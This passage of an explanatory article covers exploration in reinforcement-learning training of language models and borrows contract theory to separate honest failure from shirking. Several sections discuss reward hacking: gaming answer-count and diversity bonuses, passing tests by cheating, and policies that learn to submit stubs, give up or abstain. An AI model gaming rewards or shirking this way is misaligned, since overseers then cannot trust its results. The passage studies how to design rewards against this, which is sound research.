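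*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this is a fairly easy test because its random attempts at these problems already succeeded 23.5% of the time. The researchers also continued another run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. Accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and they concluded that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

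*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can discover new solutions, because a model can combine sub-tasks it already solves in ways it never has before. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95% brings the whole solution to 36%. The model could already do every step, but 1,024 samples would almost certainly have missed the whole solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for ordering the training problems so that easier ones prepare the model for those it never solves, as they did on the star-shaped graphs.

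Part of this dispute is about the value of k. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes nearly every problem, because a language model normally gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but point out that the base models in their test succeed within a practical number of attempts. That is a fair defence for the problems they tested, but it doesn't rule out discovery on problems where the base model's chance of success is one in a million. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that training sharpens what the model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

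### Room for unlikely tokens

The simplest remedy is to change clipping, which limits how fast token probabilities can move. GRPO may make several updates from one batch of sampled attempts. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability at sampling time. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below 1 − ε. The value of ε is commonly 0.2.

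The upper limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens. In *DAPO*'s example, a limit of 1.2 times the old probability lets a token at 0.01 rise only to about 0.012. A token at 0.9 is unrestricted, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit would let unlikely tokens fall to zero. With the higher limit, a token that reached it in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. This change raised a Qwen2.5-32B run's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 36 to 38. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the limits separately on mathematics problems and found that removing the upper one raised entropy, while removing the lower one reduced it.

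Other methods control entropy directly. An adaptive entropy bonus grows whenever entropy drops below a chosen floor. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Clip-Cov, which leaves a small share of the tokens with both high probability and high advantage out of the update, because reinforcing these tokens concentrates the policy most. KL-Cov keeps such tokens in the update but adds a penalty for changing their probabilities. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, only delays entropy collapse.

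More entropy isn't always better. Verma warns that a policy with very high entropy becomes incoherent. In a comparison from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy without reaching the best accuracy. Entropy falls both when a model stops making mistakes and when it forgets a good method, and total entropy doesn't distinguish the two. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

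### Bonuses for rare answers

A count-based bonus needs something to count. The number of possible reasoning texts is far too large, but Song and colleagues found that their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many attempts. They therefore count answers. If N is the number of times the model has given an answer to a problem during training, the bonus is

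min(1, √(1/N)).

This is the usual count-based bonus, but it counts answers instead of states. The method multiplies the bonus by 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and adds it to the advantage after GRPO has compared the rewards, so a group of eight failures still produces an update.

The model could game the bonus by reasoning normally and then writing an unusual number at the end. To prevent that, Song and colleagues exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update, so the bonus can only change the reasoning before the answer.

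The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewards returning to wrong answers too many times. A mathematics checker is consistent, so a single zero shows that an answer is wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.5 at the fourth visit. Their second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times get a positive signal and those seen more than four times get a negative one. They switch the bonus off when every attempt in a group is correct, since it would otherwise penalise the right answer for being common.

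A third version, the batch bonus, penalises repetition only within the current group of attempts. If five of eight attempts give the same answer, each of the five receives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5 before weighting. If that answer is correct, its GRPO advantage is about +0.77, and at Qwen's weight of 0.2 the penalty reduces this to +0.67, so training still reinforces the correct answer, but more slowly.

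The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are especially useful because some Qwen models improve even when their rewards are random. The scores below are percentages averaged over four test sets and three training runs on problems from the *DAPO* collection.

| Method | Final pass@1 | Final pass@32 | Best pass@1 | Best pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| Plain bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
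| Bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 24.3 | 44.8 |
| Batch bonus | 22.7 | 41.0 | 22.9 | 46.9 |

At the end of training, every bonus beats plain GRPO. At the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), plain GRPO is slightly ahead in pass@32. So the bonuses slow the loss of variety, but an overseer who wants a high pass@32 would do better to stop early. Subtracting a constant improves pass@1 in both comparisons. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Base the differences were smaller, with final pass@1 rising from 39.9 to 41.9 and final pass@32 from 58.0 to 58.9.

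Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 problems that it had failed 512 times in a row. Llama solved more of them when trained with either the bonus minus a constant or the batch bonus than with plain GRPO, but none of the methods improved its test scores meaningfully. The approach also needs short answers that a program can compare, and tasks like writing software usually don't have them.

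### Paying for difference

A diversity reward rewards an attempt for differing from the others in its group. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested two measures of difference. One uses a standard score for overlapping word sequences to compare each attempt's wording with the others'. The other is the share of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt.

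Varying its answers is much easier for a model than getting them right. On a hard problem, it can fail in eight different ways without getting closer to the answer, and a long, rambling attempt has more room for unusual phrases and formulas. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all eight attempts fail, seven with a diversity of 0.3 and a rambling one with 0.6. With a weight of 0.1, the bonuses are 0.03 and 0.06. Because the rewards don't differ in any other way, the rambling attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. A smaller weight would not change this advantage.

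Hu and colleagues limit the bonus in three ways. They cap the diversity score at 0.65 and multiply it by a weight of 0.1, so the bonus is at most 0.065, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They gradually reduce this weight during training, so that the model explores more early on and less later. They also give the bonus only to correct attempts.

Their ablation (a test that changes one part of a method at a time) shows how much the last rule matters. When they gave the bonus to all attempts, or only to wrong ones, responses became far longer and test accuracy fell badly. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct attempts avoided both problems. However, this protection depends on the verifier's accuracy. A program that passes the tests by cheating also counts as correct, and it probably looks unlike the legitimate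 solutions.

They also present the bonus as potential-based shaping, with a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But their formula keeps the potential of the finished answer instead of setting it to zero, so the guarantee does not apply. The method's protection therefore comes from its practical limits, especially the restriction to correct attempts.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

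Another approach changes the objective rather than the attempts. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains directly on pass@k, which gives a set of k attempts a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. With k = 8, a set with one correct attempt gets the same reward as a set with eight, so the policy can make risky attempts without losing reward as long as one attempt in the set succeeds.

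Two policies can have the same pass@1 of 5% but very different pass@8. If one has a 5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@8 is 34%. If the other always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, its pass@8 is still 5%. Ordinary training scores the two equally, while the new objective scores the first much higher.

It also moves weight to hard problems. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

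∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

For k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is 8 × 0.95^7 ≈ 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 8 × 0.5^7 ≈ 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the harder problem gets about 89 times as much weight. In the earlier one-weight example, ∇p was p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the hard problem and 0.25 for the easier one. The gradient in ordinary training is therefore about five times as large for the easier problem, while the gradient in training on pass@8 is about 17 times as large for the hard one. At p = 0, ∇p is zero and the policy still learns nothing.

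This can lower accuracy on the first try, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows. If an update raises the hard problem's success rate by 1 percentage point and lowers the easier one's by 5, average pass@1 falls by 2 points. Average pass@8 still rises by about 2.5 points, so the update improves the objective. That may suit a user who can check eight programs, but not one who runs only the first.

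The shift also makes verifier errors more important. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and also wrongly accepts 2% of attempts on both problems. False positives then make up about 4% of the rewarded attempts on the easier problem and 29% on the hard one, which gets most of the weight in pass@k training.

### The remedies side by side

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each kind of remedy except the bonus for rare answers. In the table, wording diversity ranges from 0 to 1, pass@1 and pass@8 are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last two columns each cover a 30-problem exam.

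| Method | Wording diversity | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | AIME 2024 pass@1024 | AIME 2025 pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 26.7 | 53.7 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Looser upper clipping | 0.805 | 40.7 | 57.4 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Entropy control | 0.549 | 41.8 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Training on pass@k | 0.441 | 41.5 | 56.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Diversity reward | 0.702 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 86.7 | 76.7 |

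The diversity-reward run also used looser clipping, so comparing it with the run that used looser clipping alone shows roughly what the reward adds, which is 2.4 points of pass@1. Oddly, the wording was less diverse with the reward. Looser clipping alone produced the most varied text and the lowest accuracy of the trained models, so some of its variety was probably useless. Training on pass@k produced the least varied text, perhaps because that objective doesn't require the attempts to differ once one of them is likely to succeed.

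The last two columns are relevant to the dispute over discovery. Hu and colleagues write that every trained model improves on the base model, but two of them score below it at 1,024 attempts on the 2024 exam, as Yue and colleagues would expect. All four score above it on the 2025 exam. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the model trained with the diversity reward beats the base model by two problems on one exam and three on the other.

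On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the diversity reward to looser clipping raised the average over the six benchmarks from 21.8 to 23.1. The score improved clearly on two of them, by 5.5 and 3.4 points, and fell slightly on two others.

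## Telling an honest failure from shirking

Hu and colleagues give the diversity reward only to correct attempts, so a risky attempt that fails earns no more than an empty one. An overseer who wants risky attempts may have to reward some failures, but an agent can also fail by doing nothing. Economists have studied this problem in workers and managers, and their main answer is to make pay depend on what happens after the failure.

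### Two periods and three actions

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an agent employed for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period, the agent can shirk, use a known method or try a new one. Shirking takes no effort and seldom succeeds. The agent and the principal know how often the known method succeeds, but not how often the new one does. The principal sees only the successes and failures.

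Suppose the known method succeeds 70% of the time and shirking 30%. The new method has a 60% chance of succeeding at first. A success suggests that the method is good and raises the chance to 95%, while a failure lowers it to 7.5%. An agent who explores tries the new method, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure. The expected number of successes is

0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.45,

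compared with 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.40 for using the known method twice. As with the caterpillar, the new option is the worse bet in the first period, but trying it is the better plan.

The principal's and the agent's interests conflict only because effort is costly to the agent. Suppose the known method costs the agent 1 per period and the new one costs 1.5. Exploring then costs 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 on average, while using the known method twice costs 2. Manso also assumes limited liability, so payments cannot be negative.

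Under the obvious contract, the principal pays the same bonus w for every success. The agent then explores only if 1.45w − 2.8 is at least 1.40w − 2, so w must be at least 16 and the principal pays at least 23.2 on average. If both methods cost 1, a bonus of 2.5 would be enough. So ordinary performance pay can motivate exploration, but it becomes very expensive when exploring takes more effort and brings only slightly more successes.

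### What the best contract pays for

The principal does better by paying for outcomes that are more likely if the agent explored. An early success is more likely with the known method (70%) than with the new one (60%), so under the best contract the principal pays nothing for it and waits for the second result. Two successes are 1.16 times as likely if the agent explored (57% against 49%), while a success followed by a failure is seven times as likely if the agent used the known method (21% against 3%).

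An agent that explores is 1.33 times as likely to fail early as one that uses the known method (40% against 30%), which makes an early failure better evidence of exploration than two successes are. However, an agent that shirks is 1.75 times as likely to fail early as one that explores (70% against 40%). If the agent was equally likely to shirk, explore or use the known method, an early failure would raise the probability that it shirked to 50% and lower the probability that it explored to 29%. The principal must therefore combine any payment for early failure with a payment for later success, which a shirker is less likely to collect.

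For these numbers, Manso's formulas give the contract below. The last column is for an agent who shirks in the first period and then uses the known method.

| Results | Payment | Exploring | Known method twice | Shirking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 7.00 | 57% | 49% | 21% |
| Success, failure | 0 | 3% | 21% | 9% |
| Failure, success | 3.15 | 28% | 21% | 49% |
| Failure, failure | 0.65 | 12% | 9% | 21% |
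| Average payment | | 4.95 | 4.15 | 3.15 |
| Average cost to the agent | | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent's net gain | | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The three plans are worth the same to the agent, so even the slightest extra payment for two successes makes exploring the best plan. The agent gets 0.65 for failing early and another 2.50 for then succeeding. An agent who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

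Now suppose the principal raises the payment for failure to 1.08 and cuts the payment for two successes to 6.46. Exploring still matches the known method, with a net gain of 2.01 from either, but shirking first now yields 2.34.

Manso's contract pays for an early failure only under two conditions. The failure must be at least as strong a sign as two successes that the agent explored rather than used the known method, and the new method must be costly enough, which in this example means more than 1.41 times the cost of the known one. If the two methods cost the same, the principal pays 4.24 for two successes, 2.50 for a success after a failure, and nothing otherwise.

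The payment for failure also saves little. Without it, the principal would have to pay 7.81 for two successes, and the average payment would rise from 4.95 to 5.15. Most of the improvement over the flat bonus comes from paying late. The best contract costs 1.45 more than the 3.50 needed to keep the agent on the known method and produces 0.05 more successes on average, so the principal should want exploration here only if a success is worth at least 29.

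Manso also describes how Bank of America tried to encourage failure directly. The bank used 25 branches to test new products and set the team responsible a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the experiments failed, because the team worried that the rest of the bank would not accept it if it failed too often. Executives considered raising the target to 40%. In the model, a quota like this would be risky on its own, because a team can also meet it with careless experiments.

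### Commitment, dismissal and feedback

The contract works only if the agent believes that the principal will pay later. If the principal can promise only one period's pay at a time, it will offer just enough in the second period to prevent shirking. The first period's payment must then provide nearly all the motivation to explore, but paying for success favours the known method and paying for failure favours shirking. With the success rates above, a sequence of one-period contracts can produce exploration only if the new method costs less than about 96% of what the known one costs. The principal can motivate repeated use of the known method without committing to later pay.

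The threat of dismissal after an early failure makes exploring more attractive relative to shirking, but less attractive relative to the known method. In the example, an agent who fails and stays on can expect a net gain of 0.75 from the second period. The threat of losing it reduces a shirker's expected gain by 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, an explorer's by 0.3 and that of an agent using the known method by 0.225. If shirking is the main temptation, Manso finds that the principal should dismiss agents more often than would be efficient once the failure has happened. If the known method is the main temptation, the principal should keep some agents whom it would then be cheaper to dismiss. A payment on dismissal, called a golden parachute when it goes to an executive, can offset part of the threat.

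Feedback is essential in this model because the agent has to know the first result to choose the second action. An agent who explores without learning the first result can at best try the new method once and then use the known one, for 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.30 expected successes, which is worse than never exploring. When the principal wants the agent to use the known method twice, Manso finds that withholding the result is better because the agent then has fewer ways to adjust its effort.

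### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas on people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose the location, price, colour, sugar content and lemon content, with more than six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but a subject who moved there had to change at least two other choices to match the old profit.

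One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs (the experiment's currency) per period. Another received half of all its profits. The third received nothing for the first ten periods and half of its profits from the last ten, so early failures did not reduce its pay.

| | Fixed wage | Half of all profits | Half of late profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | 60% | 51% | 82% |
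| Subjects at the school in period 20 | 60% | 40% | over 80% |
| Average profit per period (francs) | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Seconds per decision | 24 | 30 | 31 |

The third group did not shirk during the ten periods for which it was not paid, although a simple theory of effort predicts that it would. Even in those periods, its members spent more time on their decisions than the fixed-wage group. The fixed-wage subjects explored too, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of the third group.

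Two more groups had the third group's contract, but subjects were dismissed if their profits over the first ten periods came to less than 800 francs, which they could earn without exploring. In one of these groups, dismissed subjects received a "parachute" of 250 francs. The share of early choices outside the business district fell from 82% in the third group to 47% under the plain threat and 59% with the parachute. Among subjects who stayed to the end, 45% finished at the school under the plain threat and 65% with the parachute. The evidence for the parachute is weaker than the last two figures make it look, because they leave out the people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location at the end of the first ten periods, the parachute made no statistically significant difference.

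Profit sharing did the most harm among risk-averse subjects, but less risk-averse subjects also found the school less often under it than under the third contract. Subjects might have taken the third contract as a hint to explore, since it ignores early losses. Ederer and Manso therefore ran a version in which subjects saw both profit-based contracts and rolled a die to determine which one they got, and they report that their findings held.

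### When the agent works hard on too few ideas

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) leaves out shirking. An entrepreneur wants to solve a problem as much as the investor does, but the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur works on it. The entrepreneur can keep working on existing approaches or pay a cost c to think of a new one, which is valid with probability ν₀. Work on a valid approach eventually produces a breakthrough. The entrepreneur tries too few new approaches because they bear the whole cost of each one but receive only a share of the breakthrough's value.

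If both sides know how hard the problem is, the investor's best contract promises the entrepreneur a share of the breakthrough's value that falls over time. Once found, a new approach remains available for the rest of the search, so the investor gains most by encouraging the entrepreneur to find it early. The share falls towards c/ν₀, the smallest share at which a new approach can be worth its cost. With c = 0.5 and ν₀ = 0.85, that is 0.59.

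Uncertainty about difficulty has the opposite effect. A long run of failures may mean that the approaches are bad or that the problem is hard, and an entrepreneur who comes to believe the problem is hard will stop looking for new approaches. The investor may then raise the share to keep the search going. In one of Wu's examples, the best share falls, rises and falls again. These results cover only contracts that lead the entrepreneur to broaden the search gradually, so they don't cover deadlines.

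So rewarding late success is not always best. In Manso's model, the principal delays payment because the later result helps show what the agent did in the first period. In Wu's model, the investor already knows that the entrepreneur is working, and the danger is that the entrepreneur will work too much on one idea.

### Paying for tests that can pass by luck

We have so far assumed that every success is real. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an engineer who decides whether to test a new product feature, which the firm launches if a noisy experiment looks good enough. At a common threshold, a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time. If running a test costs the engineer 1, any launch bonus above 40 makes it profitable to test features that do nothing.

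The alternative is to give the engineer a share of the feature's long-run value, including any losses. Suppose a test costs the engineer 1 and the firm 4. The engineer bears one fifth of the total cost, so an engineer who also receives one fifth of the value will run exactly the tests that are worth their total cost.

Limited liability can make it worthwhile for the engineer to run a test with negative expected value. Suppose a test costs 5 and has a 20% chance of launching a feature worth 60, a 20% chance of launching one worth −50, and otherwise launches nothing. Its expected value is 12 − 10 − 5 = −3. The engineer's fifth of that is −0.6, so the engineer declines. If the firm can charge the engineer at most 2 for a harmful launch, the engineer expects 0.2 × 12 − 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 1 and runs the test, where 12 and 1 are the engineer's fifths of the good feature's value and the test's cost.

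Liu and colleagues find that a launch bonus can then be useful. In some cases, only a contract that combines a bonus with a share of the value both gets the engineer to run the right tests and guarantees the firm part of the gain. If the firm knows very little about the possible features, no contract of this kind guarantees it a positive fraction of the gain from every worthwhile test.

Repeated testing makes luck a bigger problem. An agent that runs twenty independent tests of worthless ideas, each with a 5% chance of passing, gets at least one pass 64% of the time. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) proposes payments that let an agent keep testing one idea for as long as it likes. The agent pays a fee C to enter, and the principal keeps a running measure of the evidence, called an e-process. If the idea is worthless, the average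 value of the e-process cannot exceed 1, no matter when the agent stops.

For example, suppose a worthless method passes each test half the time. The principal starts the evidence at 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 after every pass and by 0.5 after every failure. For a worthless method these factors average 1, so its evidence doesn't grow on average. The evidence for a method that passes 80% of the tests typically reaches 100 after about 25 tests.

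The evidence for a worthless method has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. The principal can therefore promise a payment r the first time the evidence reaches a, at an expected cost of at most r/a if the method is worthless. If the principal charges a fee of 10, it could pay 20 at level 5 and 600 at level 100, since 20/5 + 600/100 = 10. An agent with a worthless method then cannot expect a profit, no matter how it decides when to stop. This protects the principal against lucky results, but not against an error that the agent can trigger every time, because the evidence would then grow as it does for a good method.

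### How a trained policy comes to shirk

A policy's cost of effort is whatever the reward takes away for longer work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, supply a useful formula. They consider a commercial agent that answers questions with a language model and pays c for each token. The share of correct answers after x tokens is M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the highest share the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If the agent receives a fraction α of the value, the most profitable length is

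x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c),

or zero if αMk is no greater than c. With α = 1, the formula also describes the best length for a policy that earns 1 for a correct answer and loses c per token.

Let the penalty be 0.1 per thousand tokens, and let M be 80%. On an easy problem with k = 0.001, the penalty shortens the best answer to about 2,080 tokens, which gives a success rate of 70%. On a problem that takes ten times as long, with k = 0.0001, the best length is zero, so the best response is to give up at once, even though 20,000 tokens would give a success rate of 69%.

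Reasoning models may also need many tokens before they have any chance of success. If the easy problem needed 5,000 tokens of preparation, those tokens would reduce the reward by 0.5. Even the best attempt would then earn 0.70 − 0.21 − 0.50 = −0.01, slightly less than an empty answer.

A length penalty also resembles Wu's falling share, since both reward a late solution less. Wu's entrepreneur responds by trying more approaches early because he cannot stop working. A policy can stop, so the same incentive may teach it to search less.

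Group-relative training can give a tiny penalty a large effect. Suppose seven of eight attempts are stubs that score 0, and the eighth searches for a long time, fails and loses 0.01 for its length. Under GRPO, the search gets an advantage of −2.65 and each stub gets +0.38, the same as with a penalty of 0.5. *DAPO* discards tasks on which every attempt fails, which avoids this problem if it filters on correctness before applying the length penalty. Another remedy is to penalise length only among correct attempts, which removes the direct reward for failing quickly.

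Partial credit can also reward stubs. The empty function in the programming task scored 0.1, but an ambitious program that crashes would score 0, so training would favour the stub even without a length penalty.

Abstention, or declining to answer, raises a similar problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. This may be what the designer wants when users would act on a wrong answer. In training, however, it teaches the policy to abstain on problems it solves 10% of the time, where answering earns −0.8 on average. The policy could still learn to solve these problems by attempting them, because a group of eight real attempts would include a success 57% of the time, while a group of eight abstentions never would. If a wrong answer earns −0.1 instead, answering becomes worthwhile above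 a 9% chance of success, but the policy will also guess more.

In all these cases the policy is doing what the reward favours, so the reward is at fault. A short answer may also mean that the policy cannot do better. The overseer has to test for that, for instance by raising the reward for success and checking whether performance improves.

### What carries over to training

In a contract, paying for early failure can be cheaper than paying more for two successes. This reason to reward early failure doesn't apply in training, because the overseer spends no money on rewards. Limited liability doesn't apply either, because a reward can be as negative as the designer likes. Wu notes that if payments could be negative, the investor could sell the problem to the entrepreneur, who would then bear all the costs and benefits. The equivalent in training is to reward the policy with the full value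 of its results, but the overseer often observes that value with error.

If there is no length penalty and the reward counts successes correctly, exploring is already the best plan in the two-period example, with 1.45 expected successes against 1.40 for using the known method twice. But a policy still has to learn this plan, whereas Manso's agent works it out in advance. Suppose a policy tries the new method first and then responds correctly to the result with probability q, keeping the method after a success and dropping it after a failure. Its expected number of successes is 1.05 + 0.4q, which exceeds 1.40 only if q is above 0.875. A policy that responds at random averages 1.25, so training may make it abandon the new method before it has learned how to respond.

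Tolerating early failure helps here because it lowers the q the policy needs before exploring is worthwhile, which has nothing to do with wages. If the reward counts only the second attempt, trying the new method first earns 0.45 + 0.4q and using the known method twice earns 0.70, so exploring is better once q exceeds 0.625. This is close to the lemonade-stand contract that paid for the last ten periods, and training on pass@k tolerates failure across separate attempts in a similar way. An empty first attempt followed by the known method also earns 0.70, while exploring well earns 0.85, so a length penalty of more than 0.15 on the first attempt would make the empty one better.

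Manso's warning about dismissal applies to reinforcement learning even when effort carries no penalty. If the overseer ends every rollout after a first failure, exploring yields 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 expected successes and the known method yields 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19. The known method comes out ahead only because the cut-off removes the chance to recover from a failure. Manso's result on feedback also applies, since a policy can adjust to the first result only if it receives that result within the rollout, but withholding results to save on wages has no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

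Commitment means something different in training, because a promise of later pay has no effect on a policy that learns only from its scores. An outcome reward credits a failed first step, along with every other step, if the later success falls within the same rollout. A failure that only helps in a later rollout gets no credit for that success. Long rollouts with several attempts are therefore the closest thing in training to a long-term contract.

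When Sreenivas and Larson let simple learning algorithms play both principal and agent, the algorithms settled close to the predicted contract and effort, so a learner can sometimes act much like a best responder. But those algorithms chose from a menu of contracts, models and token budgets, which is easier than discovering a method that a language model almost never samples.

Manso also finds that a principal with a noisy signal of the agent's action should combine it with the results, and give it more weight as it becomes more accurate. An overseer can get such a signal by reading the attempt, which would show that the sorting program was a serious try and the empty function was not. But the policy could game a reward for looking serious, so the overseer still has to check what the attempt does.

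## How much a noisy reward can teach

The value of a noisy signal like the one in Manso's model depends on whether an employer is using it to motivate careful work cheaply or an overseer is using it to move the policy towards better attempts.

### What a signal is worth in a contract

The economist Bengt Holmström answered the employer's question in 1979 with the informativeness principle. As Xia (2026) restates it in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, adding a signal to a contract lowers the cost of motivating the agent if it contains evidence about the agent's hidden action that the existing signals lack.

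In the earlier example, careful work cost the agent 1 and succeeded 60% of the time, while careless work succeeded 20% of the time. The bonus had to be 2.5, so the principal paid 1.5 on average. Suppose an inspector watches the work and approves 80% of careful work and 30% of careless work, whether or not it succeeds. If the principal pays only for approved successes, a careful agent collects the bonus 48% of the time and a careless one 6%. The bonus can then fall to 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.38, and the average payment to 1.14.

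Suppose instead that the inspector looks only at the result and approves 90% of successes. A careful agent now gets the bonus 54% of the time and a careless one 18%, so the bonus has to be 2.78 and the average payment is again 1.5. This inspector doesn't help, because the approval depends on the agent's work only through the result.

Holmström's principle compares a set of signals with the same set plus one more. Xia compares signals when neither set contains the other, and asks when one is better regardless of what the agent's actions cost. The required condition is mildest for determining which actions the principal can motivate at all, stricter for the cost of motivating a risk-neutral agent under limited liability, and strictest for the cost of motivation in general.

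For a pass–fail verifier under limited liability, Xia's condition requires that the better verifier's passes be at least as strong evidence of a correct answer as the other's, and its failures at least as strong evidence of a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The checker's passes and failures are both stronger evidence than the judge's, so an employer who paid for correct answers would always prefer the checker.

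Other pairs have no such ranking. For example, a strict checker might accept 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while a lenient checker accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. A pass from the strict checker proves an answer correct, and a failure from the lenient checker proves it wrong. With either checker, careful work raises the chance of a pass by 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 1 / 0.12 ≈ 8.33. However, the average payment is 1.5 with the strict checker and 7.3 with the lenient one, because the principal also pays for most wrong answers under the lenient checker.

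An overseer doesn't pay for passes. What matters in training is the 12 points, and they are the same for both checkers.

### The learning signal and J

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct attempt fails. Assume for now that errors are random, meaning that they depend on whether the attempt is correct and on nothing else about it. Write r* for the intended reward, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and r for the observed reward. A correct attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

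J = 1 − a − b,

so the average observed reward is a + J r*. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers.

Putting this into the formula for the policy gradient gives

E[r ∇ log p(τ)] = J E[r* ∇ log p(τ)] + a E[∇ log p(τ)].

The last average is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. So the expected gradient is J times the gradient a perfect verifier would give. Random errors shrink it but don't change its direction, as long as J is positive.

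On the MATH-500 figures, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 ≈ 0.90 for the rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50 for the model judge. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, about 78% of the attempts that the judge passes are wrong. The policy still improves on average, because a correct attempt passes 84% of the time and a wrong one only 34%.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for J. On the same problem, a verifier that rejects every answer is 90% accurate and the judge is only 68% accurate, but the policy can't learn anything from that verifier because its J is 0.

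If one method succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, the pass rates from a judge with J = 0.5 differ by only 5 points. Detecting that smaller difference takes roughly 1/J² times as many attempts as it would with a perfect judge, or four times as many. This matters for exploration because a policy has only a few attempts at a new method to learn from.

### Learning, drift and collapse

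GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the scaling. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect for large groups. The gap between the average advantage of a correct attempt and that of a wrong one is

J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = a + Jp,

where p is the policy's chance of success and q its chance of passing the verifier. The chance of success then changes at a rate proportional to (J/σ)[p(1 − p)]².

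If J is positive, p rises towards 1, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0. If J is 0, p has no systematic trend, though it can drift because of chance in sampling. Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise changes how fast the policy learns, but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems while randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with groups of eight attempts. The table shows the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on its first try, and the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

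| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
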